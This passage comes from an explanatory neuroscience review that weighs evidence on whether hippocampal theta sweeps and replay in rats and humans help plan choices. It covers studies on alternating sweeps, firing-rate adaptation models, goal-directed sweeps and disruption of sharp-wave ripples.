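Other results from the same rats make this less convincing. Prefrontal sequences predicted the rat's choice about as well on error trials as on correct ones, so they may reflect a decision the rat had already made. Some hippocampal place cells also fire at different rates on the stem depending on which arm the rat is heading for, and when Tang and colleagues decoded hippocampal activity in 120-millisecond windows, it predicted the choice all along the stem. They suggest that on error trials the rat had probably picked its destination before it left the central arm's reward well. If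 so, the rat had little left to decide when the sweeps occurred at the fork.

The experiment shows that the hippocampus represents an unchosen continuation, the arm the rat could enter but doesn't, but it can't show that this representation contributes to the choice, because the team recorded activity without changing it.

### Alternation without a fork

If sweeps alternate because a rat has two options, they should stop alternating when it has none. The recordings by Vollan and colleagues included 16 rats looking for scattered crumbs in an open box 1.5 metres square. The team recorded from the hippocampus, from the medial entorhinal cortex, which provides much of the hippocampus's input, and from the neighbouring parasubiculum. Many entorhinal neurons are grid cells, which fire at places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor.

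The sweeps still alternated, running in straight lines at about 24 degrees to one side of the rat's head, then to the other. They alternated in 80% of groups of three successive sweeps, compared with 61% after the team shuffled the directions. The rhythm did not follow the rat's footsteps or side-to-side head movements. When the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex both produced a sweep in the same cycle, the sweeps pointed to the same side 70% of the time, and the hippocampal sweep came about 19 milliseconds later.

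The alternation continued in the dark, in a room the rat had never visited, and during REM sleep. Sweeps also went over the edges of raised tracks into empty space and through the walls of the box. A rat can't walk through air or walls, so at least these sweeps can't represent paths it might take.

Vollan and colleagues propose that alternation is an efficient way to cover the surroundings. They simulated an agent that aims each sweep in the direction that overlaps least with its earlier sweeps. When the agent moved in a straight line, it settled into alternating between 33 degrees left and 33 degrees right. When they moved it along the rats' real paths and gave it the rats' earlier sweep directions, its next sweep went to the same side as the rat's in 69% of cycles. The match was best when the memory of each sweep faded by half every 215 milliseconds, less than two theta cycles, so the rule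 needs to keep track of little more than the last sweep or two.

Because sweeps are centred on the direction of the head, they would follow it into each arm in turn during vicarious trial and error, even if the rat were only looking around. This could account for some of what Johnson and Redish saw at choice points in their older recordings, but it doesn't explain why the sweeps changed with practice unless the head movements changed too.

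The open-field results show that alternation does not require a choice. They are weaker evidence about what happens at a real fork, because a rat looking for scattered crumbs has no particular place to go. Vollan and colleagues acknowledge that training in a structured maze might align sweeps with the available paths.

### How a straight sweep ends up in an arm

The open-field sweeps were straight, while the sweeps in T-mazes seemed to run up the stem and turn a corner. Because a decoder always returns a place on the track, it can show a turn even if the sweep doesn't turn.

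Nakano, Barry and Clopath tested this with a simulation in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (2026). Their simulated rat ran up a T-maze with tracks 10 centimetres wide. For the first half of each 100-millisecond theta cycle, the entorhinal signal stayed at the rat's position. For the second half, it moved away in a straight line at 8 metres a second, regardless of the maze's shape. Its direction alternated each cycle between 20 degrees to the left and 20 degrees to the right of the rat's heading.

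Each sweep therefore covered 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 metres, or 40 centimetres. It ended 40 × cos 20° ≈ 38 centimetres ahead of the rat and 40 × sin 20° ≈ 14 centimetres to one side. The decoder places that endpoint differently depending on how far the rat still has to go.

| Rat's distance from the crossbar | Where a left sweep really ends | Nearest place on the track |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 42 cm short of the crossbar, 14 cm left of the stem | The stem, 38 cm ahead of the rat |
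| 40 cm | 2 cm short of the crossbar's midline, 14 cm left of the stem | The left arm, 14 cm from the junction |
| 20 cm | 18 cm beyond the crossbar, 14 cm left of the stem | The left arm, 14 cm from the junction |

In the simulation, each place cell fired according to the signal's straight-line distance from the cell's place field, so the decoder tended to return a place on the track near the signal. Low on the stem, left and right sweeps both looked like ordinary forward sweeps. Near the fork, they appeared to enter the left arm on one cycle and the right arm on the next. The result was the same when some place cells had fields outside the maze, and when three groups of simulated grid cells replaced the single entorhinal signal.

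The simulation shows that visits can alternate between the arms without any representation of a choice. To find out whether the same thing happens in a real brain, Nakano and colleagues examined recordings that Vollan's team had made from a rat on an M-shaped maze, a T-maze whose arms bend back at the ends. The track therefore also has corners where the rat can go only one way. The recordings covered 287 hippocampal cells and 681 cells in and around the entorhinal cortex.

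At the fork, hippocampal sweeps alternated between the arms, as Kay and colleagues had found. Entorhinal cells that prefer leftward directions fired before hippocampal cells for the left arm, and the same held on the right. The entorhinal cells led by about 35 milliseconds on average, or around 20 when the team included cells that alternated less strongly.

The alternation also appeared where the rat had little or nothing to decide. On return trips the correct turn was always into the stem, yet sweeps alternated between the stem and the opposite arm. At an outer corner, cells with fields in the corner alternated with cells whose fields lay around the bend. Entorhinal activity came first in both cases. The pattern held at most corners, but in one direction of travel the grouping of hippocampal cells was not significant.

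A further comparison tested whether the sweeps were straight. *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession* (Chu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which the hippocampus itself makes sweeps cycle between the arms of a T-maze, with no need for straight sweeps from elsewhere. If sweeps follow the track, they should reach further into the arms as the rat approaches the fork, and cells for the arms should fire most at the fork itself. If sweeps are straight, they should start to overshoot, as in the last row of the table, so those cells should fire most a little before the fork.

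In the recordings, firing peaked before the fork. This is only weak evidence for straight sweeps, because the test used 21 cells and was barely significant. The test also compared the fork with whichever position had the highest average firing rate, and some position will usually beat the fork by chance.

The main limitation is that all the real data came from one rat. It had reached nearly perfect performance before surgery, and the sweeps Johnson and Redish recorded had become shorter by that stage. A rat still learning the maze might show something different at the fork. The timing is also inconclusive, because another region could drive both the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus with different delays.

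Some hippocampal activity also doesn't fit a straight 40-centimetre sweep. Nakano and colleagues point to a 2024 preprint by Comrie and colleagues, who found that activity within theta cycles could represent distant parts of a maze and changed with the rules and rewards. So the simulation explains the regular alternation near a fork better than it explains hippocampal activity during theta as a whole.

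### Why cells would take turns

If no choice is needed for alternation, something in the circuit must produce it. The leading explanation is firing-rate adaptation, which means that a neuron becomes harder to drive after it has been firing for a while. Ji, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation*, show how this could work. They describe the adaptation a of a cell by

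τₐ · da/dt = −a + m · f,

where f is the cell's firing rate, m is the strength of adaptation and τₐ sets how slowly it changes. The model subtracts a from the cell's input. While the cell fires, a climbs towards m · f, and when the cell falls silent, a fades away.

The model begins with a ring of cells, one for each direction the rat might face. Neighbouring cells excite each other and all the cells share inhibition, so activity gathers in a single bump on the ring. Sensory input holds the bump near the direction of the head. The cells under the bump adapt and respond less, so the bump slides towards neighbours that have adapted less, say to the left. The sensory input pulls it back, but now the cells on the left have adapted, so it swings to the right. A theta rhythm from the medial septum sets the pace by strengthening and weakening the input several times a second. The ring then pushes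 activity in a sheet of grid cells towards the same side as the bump, which produces a sweep through space.

Adaptation can also produce alternation with just two groups of cells, one for each side. Suppose each group receives an input of 1, and the group with the larger input after subtracting its adaptation fires on each theta cycle. Firing sets a group's adaptation to 0.5, and each silent cycle halves it. If the left group fires first, its net input drops to 0.5 while the right group's is still 1, so the right group fires next. The left group's adaptation has now fallen to 0.25, so its net input is 0.75, compared with 0.5 on the right. The left group fires again, and the two keep alternating without using any information about an arm, a route or food.

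In the full simulation, the direction signal swung 17 degrees to either side of the head and the position signal about 25 degrees, close to the values in rats. When Ji and colleagues removed adaptation, both signals simply followed the animal. The team chose several of the model's settings to give sweeps a realistic angle and length, which weakens the match in angles as evidence for the model. A better test was the model's prediction that direction cells that skip every other theta cycle should respond to a wider range of directions than cells that fire on every cycle. Recordings from the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, confirmed this.

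Alternation might also be built into the wiring, which, like adaptation, wouldn't require the rat to evaluate anything. Circuits in the spinal cord switch between left and right to produce walking, and the navigation system could contain something similar. A 2026 conference abstract, *A bihemispheric circuit mechanism underlies alternating theta sweeps in parahippocampal networks*, reports that suppressing the entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum in one hemisphere biased sweeps towards the opposite side. This suggests that the two hemispheres contribute differently to left and right sweeps, but adaptation could still be what makes the sweeps alternate.

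### Sweeps that turn towards a goal

A circuit that alternates by default may still respond to the animal's goal. This is hard to test on an ordinary maze because a rat heading for food usually looks and runs towards it, so a sweep straight ahead could reflect the direction of the food, the rat's gaze or its movement.

*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from a maze that separates them. The Honeycomb maze has 61 hexagonal platforms that researchers can raise and lower individually. A rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds, often turning around on the spot. Two neighbouring platforms then rise, and the rat steps onto one of them. It repeats this until it reaches an unmarked goal platform whose position it has to remember. Because the researchers choose which platforms rise, the rat often can't move straight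 towards the goal.

The team decoded 137,651 sweeps from five rats and measured how closely they clustered around each direction. For N sweeps at angles θᵢ from some reference direction, they calculated

R = (1/N) · √((Σ cos θᵢ)² + (Σ sin θᵢ)²).

R is 1 if every sweep has the same angle and close to 0 if the angles are spread evenly around the circle. Sweeps that alternate 24 degrees to either side of the head's direction, as in the open field, would have an R of cos 24°, or 0.91, and their average would point straight ahead. A rhythm tied to the head should therefore produce angles that cluster tightly around the head's direction.

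On the Honeycomb maze, sweeps clustered most strongly around the goal direction, moderately around the movement direction and weakly around the head direction. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps ran backwards relative to its movement. In four rats that learned a new goal, sweeps favoured the new location over the old one. Sweeps also grew longer with distance to the goal, as Wikenheiser and Redish had found, but they grew longer with running speed too.

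Sweeps that alternated 24 degrees to either side of the goal would also give an R of 0.91 for the goal direction. So clustering around the goal doesn't show whether the left–right rhythm had stopped or had continued around a new central direction.

Yu and colleagues tested whether sweeps were related to performance by comparing the last five seconds of waiting before correct choices (steps to the platform nearer the goal) with the same period before errors. They corrected for distance because rats made more errors far from the goal, where sweeps were already more tightly clustered. After the correction, sweeps pointed more consistently to the goal before correct choices than before errors. But sweep direction did not correlate significantly with the direction the rat then faced or moved, so the sweeps were unlikely to be simply preparation for movement.

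This is good evidence against a fixed rhythm, but it isn't yet evidence of deliberation. During those five seconds, the rat did not know which two platforms would rise, so its sweeps could not have been comparing them. The rat also couldn't have taken a straight line to the goal, because that line crossed lowered platforms. The sweeps look more like a pointer to a remembered place, which could help the rat judge its options once they appeared. The link to correct choices is also a correlation across five rats. A rat that remembers the goal well, or is paying attention, might have better-aimed sweeps and make better choices without one causing the other.

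Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis on recordings from four rats in an open arena with 36 reward wells. The rats alternated between returning to a known well and searching for food at an unpredictable one. The sweeps' alignment with the goal roughly doubled when the rats returned to the known well. Because the animals and the arena were the same in both conditions, the difference must come from something about the task, such as the rat knowing where to go.

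A small change to the adaptation model can reproduce this behaviour. Yu and colleagues gave the ring of direction cells an extra input that favours the goal direction. The simulated sweeps then pointed mostly to the goal, but returned to alternating left and right without the input.

In the example with two groups of cells, the goal can be represented by adding a bonus to the right-hand group's input. A bonus of 0.1 is too small to interrupt the alternation. With a bonus of 0.3, the pattern settles into right, right, left, so two sweeps in three go towards the goal. With 0.6, every sweep goes right, because the right-hand group's input never drops below 1.1 and the left-hand group's can't exceed 1. The same circuit can therefore alternate steadily, favour the goal or sweep only towards it, depending on the strength of one input.

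However, the model receives the goal's direction as an input, so it shows how a goal could steer a sweep but not how the brain works out where the goal is. Yu and colleagues suggest that the signal might come from the prefrontal cortex or from the retrosplenial cortex, which represents important places relative to the animal and to its surroundings. If there is any step-by-step computation, it may happen in one of these regions, with the sweep only displaying the result.

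### Chasing bait and backing out of a tunnel

Vollan's team has since found that the left–right rhythm they had reported is flexible. *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* (Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues, August 2026) reported that sweeps follow moving targets, turn before a stationary rat turns its head, and reverse when the rat walks backwards. The rats did not need to learn a goal's location beforehand.

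Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain's Searchlight* (2026) describes the experiments in more detail. The researchers tied food to a string on a fishing rod and moved it unpredictably while a rat chased it. The sweeps narrowed from a wide alternating pattern to a beam directed at the food. When the food darted away and the rat briefly lost it, the sweeps turned to the new position before the head did.

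This could still be a sign that the brain was preparing to turn the body. So the team looked for moments when the food swung around behind the rat and the rat had to turn its head the other way. The sweeps followed the food, and in some cases pointed at it while the rat sat completely still. Head-direction cells in the thalamus continued to track the head throughout, so the sweeps no longer matched the brain's basic head-direction signal.

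The opposite worry is that the sweeps follow a moving piece of food by reflex. To test this, the team used a dead-end tunnel too narrow for a rat to turn around in. After eating the reward at the far end, the rat had to back out. Just before it moved, the direction signal rotated 180 degrees to point towards the exit, although the rat's head still faced forwards and there was no moving target.

Each experiment leaves open an explanation that the other partly rules out. The tunnel result could reflect a signal that prepares movement, because the rat then moved that way. The chase result is hard to explain through movement but could reflect a response to the senses. Both results could be explained if sweeps point to whatever currently matters to the rat. The researchers call this attention-like, but Edvard Moser, one of the team's leaders, acknowledges that showing full attention would also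 require evidence that the rat is ignoring something else.

These results show that the animal's situation can steer a sweep toward what matters within moments. They don't show that the rat uses sweeps to decide between alternatives, because the chase has only one piece of food and the tunnel has only one way out.

A third group found both kinds of sweep in the same animals. *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, from Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz's laboratory at Cornell, reports left–right sweeps that do not depend on learning and goal-directed sweeps that do. According to Mesa (2026), in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, the rats either searched for water at random or learned three locations that changed between sessions. During random search, the sweeps alternated. Once the rats had learned where to go, sweeps towards the goals appeared among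 the alternating ones.

In the open arena, these rats' goal-directed sweeps predicted the path ahead, whereas on the Honeycomb maze sweeps did not correlate with later movement. This may be because a rat in the open can run straight to its goal, so any sweep towards the goal also points along its upcoming path. The Honeycomb maze separates the direction of the goal from the direction of movement, which makes it the better test of which one sweeps follow.

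Mesa reports growing agreement that sweeps scan the surroundings by default and switch to a target when the animal has one. The evidence from the three groups supports this well, but it does not show whether goals and moving targets act through the same mechanism. Researchers also still disagree about what the targeted sweeps are for. Redish regards them as some kind of planning signal, while Moser describes them as a short-distance mechanism and notes that planning takes more than a sweep provides.

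The M-maze is a particular problem for a simple goal signal. Because its arms bend back, a rat running up the stem has its next reward behind it, so a sweep aimed straight at the reward would point away from the fork. Nakano and colleagues note that it is unclear how such a signal could help the rat choose an arm, unless it points to an intermediate target such as the next turn.

### Would the rat choose differently without the sweep?

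To show that sweeps guide choices, an experiment must change the sweeps and observe the choice. The closest results come from disrupting the medial septum, as Wang and colleagues did. Their rats made more mistakes once the sweeps broke down, but theta is active throughout a run, so the mistakes could have come from poor learning as easily as from poor deliberation.

Later experiments limited the disruption to particular parts of the maze. Quirk and colleagues, as cited by Nakano and colleagues, found that disruption impaired performance when applied on the return arm but not on the central stem, just before the choice. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no effect from stimulating the septum while rats ran up the stem. If rats needed to sweep down both arms to choose, disruption on the stem should have impaired performance the most. The results fit better with the idea that theta helps the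 rat store a memory of where it has just been.

Experiments that disturb theta are not decisive, because they may weaken sweeps without abolishing them. Rats can also solve an alternation task without sweeps, for instance by using place cells whose firing on the stem depends on the arm ahead. A harder choice might require sweeps.

Nakano and colleagues propose an F-maze to settle part of the question. It offers the same choices as a T-maze, but both arms leave the stem on the right, one further up than the other. A circuit that sweeps left and right by default would not alternate between two right-hand arms. If the sweeps did alternate between the arms, the layout of the task must be shaping them. If they did not, and rats did worse than on a T-maze, that would suggest the ordinary left–right sweeps help rats choose. If rats did equally well on both mazes, that would suggest they don't need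 those sweeps to choose.

The experiments on single hemispheres could lead to a more direct test. If suppressing one side reliably biases sweeps to the left, researchers could suppress that side just before the rat reaches the fork and check whether it turns left more often. They would also have to show that the suppression doesn't make the rat turn left when it has no choice to make.

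## Does replay plan the next choice?

On most mazes, theta sweeps are too short to reach the food. A replay can cover the whole route, and a rat that has stopped before a choice has time for several replays. So if any activity in the hippocampus lets a rat try out complete routes before running one, replay is a better candidate than a theta sweep.

In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that rats pausing at the end of a track replayed the run they had just finished, in reverse. The following year Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki reported forward replay before a run and reverse replay after it on the same track. This suggests that rats use forward replay to plan the coming run and reverse replay to learn from the last one.

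But the direction of a replay doesn't establish its function. A rat running back and forth on a track has already taken its upcoming path dozens of times, so a forward replay could be a memory. A reverse replay could be part of a plan, since one way to plan a route is to work backwards from the destination.

Reverse replay is also an efficient way to learn. Suppose four places lie in a row, with food worth 16 just past the fourth. All four places start with a value of zero, and each step of a replay sets one place's value to half the value of whatever comes next. If the rat replays the places in running order, the first three stay at zero and only the fourth gains a value, 8. It takes four forward replays for any value to reach the first place. A single reverse replay gives the places values of 8, 4, 2 and 1, from the fourth back to the first. By learning from its last run, the rat has also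 improved its next choice, so learning and planning aren't cleanly separate.

The recordings don't always fit the simple division either. Reviewers of *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* objected that its sequences for an arm the rats had only seen ran in reverse about as often as forward. If the sequences represented a route to the food, one might expect most of them to run forward. A better test is to compare the content of replay with what the animal does next.

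### Routes to a remembered well

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, made this comparison in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells in the floor. Four rats alternated between searching for liquid chocolate in a randomly chosen well and returning to a Home well, which always held the next reward. Home moved to a new position each day. No random well repeated during the first 19 trials of a day, so every trip Home was a new combination of start and destination.

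The team recorded 103 to 250 active cells at a time and found 2,028 replays over two days, lasting about a tenth of a second on average. When a rat was away from Home, its replays ended at Home more often than at any other well. Time spent at Home couldn't explain this, because replays did not end more often at other wells where rats had spent longer. Replays that began at Home were not more likely to end at the last random well, which was never the right place to go next.

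To compare replays with the rat's path, Pfeiffer and Foster drew concentric circles around the rat, 2 centimetres apart. They measured the angle between the points where the replay and the rat's later path first crossed each circle, and did the same with the path the rat had just taken. Replays that began away from Home lay much closer to the future path than to the past one. This was also true in the first 19 trials, so the replays were not simply copies of one earlier trip.

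Replay might match the future path without helping to choose it. Replays tend to begin at the rat's own position, and they might end at Home because the rat has often found food there. The rat then goes Home because it wants the chocolate, so the replay would match its path even if it had no effect on the rat's decision.

One result is hard to explain this way. When a rat was about to go somewhere other than Home, its replays still matched the path it was about to take, and they represented Home less than replays before trips Home did. So the content of replay changed with the rat's next move, even within the same day and arena. The rats also did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the replays were not just lines straight ahead.

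This is good evidence that replay can contain information about the rat's next path, but weaker evidence that replay guides the rat, because the rat might decide where to go first and then replay the route. Pfeiffer and Foster suggest that replay may strengthen a route in advance, so that place cells can guide the rat along it later, perhaps with the help of theta sweeps. They also note that experiments in an arena without barriers can't test whether replay finds the best route around an obstacle.

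Other evidence is mixed. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* reports that ripples quickly come to represent a goal during learning, even without theta sweeps towards it. But *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to an unchanging goal without a working hippocampus, so such routes don't require hippocampal replay. Pfeiffer and Foster's task is more likely to need the hippocampus because Home changes daily.

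### More replay when planning pays

Wimmer and colleagues varied how useful planning was to 24 volunteers and measured whether replay changed with it. The volunteers learned two "worlds" of pictures. Each world had two paths of three pictures, and each path led to a payout of 0 to 9 points that drifted over time. A trial could begin with either of two pairs of shapes, both leading to the same two paths.

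Suppose a volunteer picks a diamond from the first pair and earns 9 points. If she next sees the same pair, she can pick the diamond again, but if she sees the second pair, she has to know which of its shapes leads to the same path. The volunteers did this well. After a high score, they were equally likely to return to the same path whichever pair they saw.

Before volunteers chose, MEG showed stronger forward replay of the current world's paths when the starting pair had changed (regression coefficient 0.14, interval 0.06 to 0.22). Replay of the other world's paths did not increase. The increase for the current world's paths was similar whether volunteers went on to choose or reject the path, so it was not just preparation for an action they had already selected.

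The difficulties with detecting human replay also apply here, though this result compares trials within the same people, which avoids the problem of baselines that differ between people. The need to plan explained the results better than remembering how long ago a starting pair had last appeared. But the volunteers made only one decision per trial, and they could have made it by remembering which shape led to which path, without going through the pictures. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating the paths step by step was not strictly necessary. They also found no difference in replay that would show how people chose one path over the other.

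After the volunteers saw their points, by contrast, backward replay favoured the paths of the world that was not on the screen, and it was stronger when that world had appeared less often recently. When backward replay had been strong, choices on the next visit to that world followed the learned values more consistently. The researchers interpret this as evidence that replay preserves older memories. Forward replay also occurred after feedback but was unrelated to anything they tested, which is another reason not to infer replay's function from its direction.

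### Eight arms and a goal that moves

In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, the rat's next destination was often also the place with the most rewards. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*, designed a task that separates the two. Four rats worked in a maze with a central box and eight arms. At any time, only one arm, the goal, gave rewards. After 4 to 15 rewards, it stopped without warning, and the rat had to search for a new goal.

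Each trial had enforced pauses. The rat first poked its nose into a home port for a small reward. One of two central ports then lit up at random, and the rat had to hold its nose there for about 2 to 20 seconds before it could choose an arm. If replay plans the choice, these pauses would be a good time for it to occur. Randomizing the central port kept the rats from learning a fixed series of movements.

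Gillespie and colleagues decoded the ripples with a state-space decoder and called an event remote if it mainly represented a section of the maze the rat was not in. In the four rats, 35.1%, 41.1%, 34.5% and 47.2% of ripples had remote content. The team then counted how often the remote events before a choice represented each arm. With eight arms, each would account for 12.5% of these events by chance.

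During searches, about 20% of these events represented the previous goal, an arm the rat had left at least one trial earlier and was not about to enter. The arm the rat was about to enter was represented slightly more often than chance in only two of the four rats. The arm it had just visited was represented less often than chance. The same pattern held once the rats had found the new goal and were returning to it repeatedly.

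Some arms belong to more than one category, so the team also used a regression that estimates the effect of each category separately:

log(expected replays of an arm) = β₀ + β₁ · future + β₂ · past + β₃ · previous goal.

Each category is coded 1 if it applies to the arm on that trial and 0 otherwise. The coefficients are on a log scale, so a β of 0.69 doubles the number of replays. On search trials, being the previous goal roughly doubled an arm's replays. Being the future arm produced a small increase in three rats and no significant increase in the fourth.

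Replay of the current goal became prominent only gradually, increasing once the rat had collected about five rewards there. This could explain why earlier experiments with a fixed, familiar goal found so much replay of the upcoming path. But the number of rewards explained only 1.2% to 3.3% of the variation between trials, so other influences on replay were much larger.

Averages could still hide a link between replay and individual choices, so the team compared trials on which rats returned to the known goal with trials on which they went to the wrong arm. If errors came from a failure to replay the goal arm, error trials should contain less replay of it. Three rats showed no consistent difference, and the fourth replayed the goal arm more on error trials. Replay of the arm the rat was about to choose was as common on error trials as on correct trials in two rats, and more common on error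 trials in the other two.

The team then used the number of replays to predict whether a trial would be correct. They used equal numbers of correct and error trials, so guessing would be right half the time, and tested the predictions on trials left out of the fitting. Accuracy was at or very close to 50% whether they used replays of the future arm, the current goal or all four categories together. With 614 to 1,308 trials per rat, even 55% accuracy would probably have been distinguishable from chance.

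Replay of the previous goal was no more or less likely before visits to that arm than before visits to others, which is evidence against the idea that replay warns a rat away from an arm that no longer holds a reward. The rats also kept replaying the old goal for far longer than a warning would require. They stopped favouring it within a few trials, yet replayed it more than unrewarded arms through at least two further changes of goal. Among arms that had never held a reward, the rats replayed those they hadn't visited for five trials more than those they had visited in the last one or two.

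These results don't depend heavily on the state-space decoder, a type that can mistake persistent firing for replay. The team got the same main results with a simpler decoder that used 20-millisecond windows, and when they left out events that stayed in one place. They also found no consistent link when they separately analysed events that moved outwards from the box and the last event before each choice.

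If replay helps a rat compare options, the rat should also replay the ones it rejects, so the content needn't predict the choice. Gillespie and colleagues answer that many trials had no replay of the chosen arm at all, and that the rest of the brain would have to ignore frequent replays of old goals while using the few relevant ones. They know of no evidence that the brain does this, but they don't rule it out.

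The task may also have made planning unnecessary. Once a rat had found the goal, it only needed to remember one arm. During a search, it didn't know where the goal was, so replay couldn't show it. The rats were highly trained and knew the maze well. The experiment is strong evidence that replay didn't determine which arm the rat chose in this task, but it doesn't rule out that role in a task where the rat has to put together a new route.

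Earlier findings on upcoming choices are similarly mixed. Gillespie and colleagues discuss work by Shin and colleagues, in which the content of hippocampal replay did not predict the next path, but the prefrontal cortex was better coordinated with replays of that path than with replays of the alternative. The choice may therefore be made elsewhere in the brain, a possibility that the theta sweep results also leave open. In a 2017 experiment by Wu and colleagues, rats replayed a place where they had received a shock, then avoided it. That replay could be a plan to stay away or just a strong memory of the shock.

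### Changing a value for later

Replay could help a rat make later choices, without affecting its very next one, by correcting stored values. The reinforcement-learning algorithm SR-Dyna similarly replays past experience to update a successor representation. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* draws a direct parallel between this offline replay and replay in the hippocampus.

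Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw developed this idea in 2018. They proposed that an animal should first replay the experience that will most improve its future choices:

usefulness of a replay = gain × need.

Gain is how much more reward the animal would expect from a place if the replay changed what it did there. Need is how often it expects to return to that place, with later visits counting for less, as in the successor representation.

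In the T-maze from the first section, a right turn is worth 1 and a left turn 0.5. If the experimenter puts eight pellets in the left dish and carries the rat there, a left turn becomes worth 8 × ½ × ½ = 2, but the rat's stored value for it is still 0.5. Replaying the route from the fork to the dish would correct the stored value and switch the rat's choice from right to left, a gain of 2 − 1 = 1. With only three pellets, the left turn would be worth 0.75 and the right turn would still be better, so the gain would be zero. Even a gain of 1 would be useless if the rat never expected to return to the fork.

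This theory can explain both directions of replay. An unexpected reward changes the value of the places that lead to it, so working backwards from the reward is useful. Before a run, need is greatest for the places just ahead, which favours forward replay. The theory also implies that a replay can improve a choice the rat won't face for another ten minutes, so the lack of a link between replay and the next arm doesn't rule out planning in this wider sense.

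Some evidence supports the idea that replay updates stored values. According to Gillespie and colleagues, Igata and colleagues found that rats replayed an improved route several trials before they began to use it regularly. In *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience*, Gomperts, Kloosterman and Wilson studied the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that signals when a reward is better or worse than expected. They found that many of its reward-responsive cells were coordinated with awake replay of recent experience. Replay could plausibly change stored values through these cells, but how strongly they took part did not predict the rats' performance from trial to trial.

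The timing of replay in people may depend on when it would be useful. Wimmer and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Yunzhe Liu and colleagues, in which replay after feedback helped people update the value of options other than the one they had just chosen. That experiment used a single environment, so people could prepare for the next trial. Wimmer's volunteers didn't know which of two worlds would come next, and replay linked to planning occurred just before they chose.

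The eight-arm maze results are harder for the theory to explain. Once the old goal stopped providing reward, a few replays should have been enough to lower its value, leaving little for further replays to correct. Yet the rats kept replaying the old goal after their behaviour had changed. The researchers chose each new goal from arms that had not yet been rewarded in that session, so an old goal would not be rewarded again that day, except in the rare sessions that ran through all eight arms. The rats may not have known this rule, but they were already acting as though the old goal was no longer special.

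Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay preserves memories of places, especially those that have often held rewards or that the rat hasn't visited lately. A later planning process could use those memories, possibly through theta sweeps. Planning the next choice, updating values and preserving memories would leave different patterns in the data.

| If awake replay mainly... | It should favour | After an arm stops paying | Blocking replay of one arm should |
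|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the next choice | Arms the rat could choose now | Replay should fade once the arm is no longer an option worth considering | Change the choice that follows |
| Updates values | Places where new information would change a later choice | Replay should rise while the value is wrong, then fall | Leave the rat using the old value |
| Preserves memories | Places with many past rewards or no recent visit | Replay can continue for a long time | Gradually weaken the memory of that arm |

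The empty-dish test from the first section could help separate value updating from preservation if the experimenter also recorded replay before the next run. If replay updates values, rats that replay the path from the fork to the empty dish should be more likely to turn left, even if the replay happened long before the choice. If replay only preserves the map, replaying that path should not predict which rats switch. Rats that relied on a successor representation could switch without any replay, so the blocked-arm test would be stricter.

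### What happens when ripples stop

Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, intervened directly. Their rats learned the same alternation rule as those in Tang and colleagues' experiment, in a W-shaped maze. The outbound choice, from the centre to a side arm, depended on remembering which side arm the rat had last visited, but the return to the centre did not.

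When a computer detected a ripple as the rats ran the task, it triggered a small electrical pulse that ended the ripple within 25 milliseconds of its start and silenced most hippocampal output for about a tenth of a second. Six rats received this pulse. Four control rats received the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds later, after the ripple had passed, and four more had no implant.

Over eight days, the rats without normal ripples made more mistakes when leaving the centre, but returned to it as well as the others. All six learned the outbound rule more slowly than any of the eight comparison rats, a split that would occur by chance only once in 3,003 times. Their place fields were as stable as the control group's, and the usual reactivation during later rest was intact, so the problem was not a general failure of the place map or of later consolidation.

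Awake ripples therefore matter for this task, but the result doesn't show which function of the ripples the rats lost. The outbound choice requires remembering the last arm as well as choosing the next one, and the rats were still learning the rule. When Jadhav and colleagues switched three trained control rats to ripple disruption, their performance fell, which is some evidence of an immediate effect. But these rats could have lost a memory of the last arm rather than a preview of the next. In other experiments, rats still memorised new reward locations without normal awake ripples, so ripple disruption doesn't impair every spatial task.

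Another way to test the planning account is to see whether ripples occur when rats appear to deliberate. *Interplay between Hippocampal Sharp-Wave-Ripple Events and Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* (Papale, Zielinski and colleagues, 2016) reports recordings from six rats at a T-junction. One side gave a single pellet after one second, and the other gave three pellets after a longer delay. The longer delay grew by one second each time a rat chose the larger reward and shrank by one second each time it chose the smaller one.

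In a typical session, the rats first explored both sides, then adjusted the delay by favouring one side, and finally alternated sides to keep it steady. Vicarious trial and error occurred on 25% of laps in the first phase, 33% in the second and 14% in the last. Theta dominated while a rat looked back and forth at the junction, and decoded activity represented the two sides in separate theta cycles. The ripples occurred at the food sites.

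The rats had slightly fewer ripples at the food site both before and after laps with vicarious trial and error. This relationship was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it explained only about 0.01% of the variation in ripple rate across more than 11,000 laps, so we can infer little from it about any individual decision.

The effect of disrupting ripples was much larger. Papale and colleagues reanalysed the W-maze data and found that rats with disrupted ripples did more vicarious trial and error on the outbound trip, by about 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 73% of passes in the disrupted group would exceed the average control pass. Extra mistakes did not fully explain the increase. Their tiny p-value is less informative, because it was calculated as if thousands of passes by a few rats were independent.

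These results suggest that ripples reduce the need for later hesitation. A rat might settle on its next arm while still at the food site, or it might store a clearer memory of the maze and so feel less uncertain at the fork. Either would reduce vicarious trial and error. But if a rat compares its options while looking back and forth, ripple replay is unlikely to carry out that comparison, because ripples are largely absent then.

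### Blocking one path at a time

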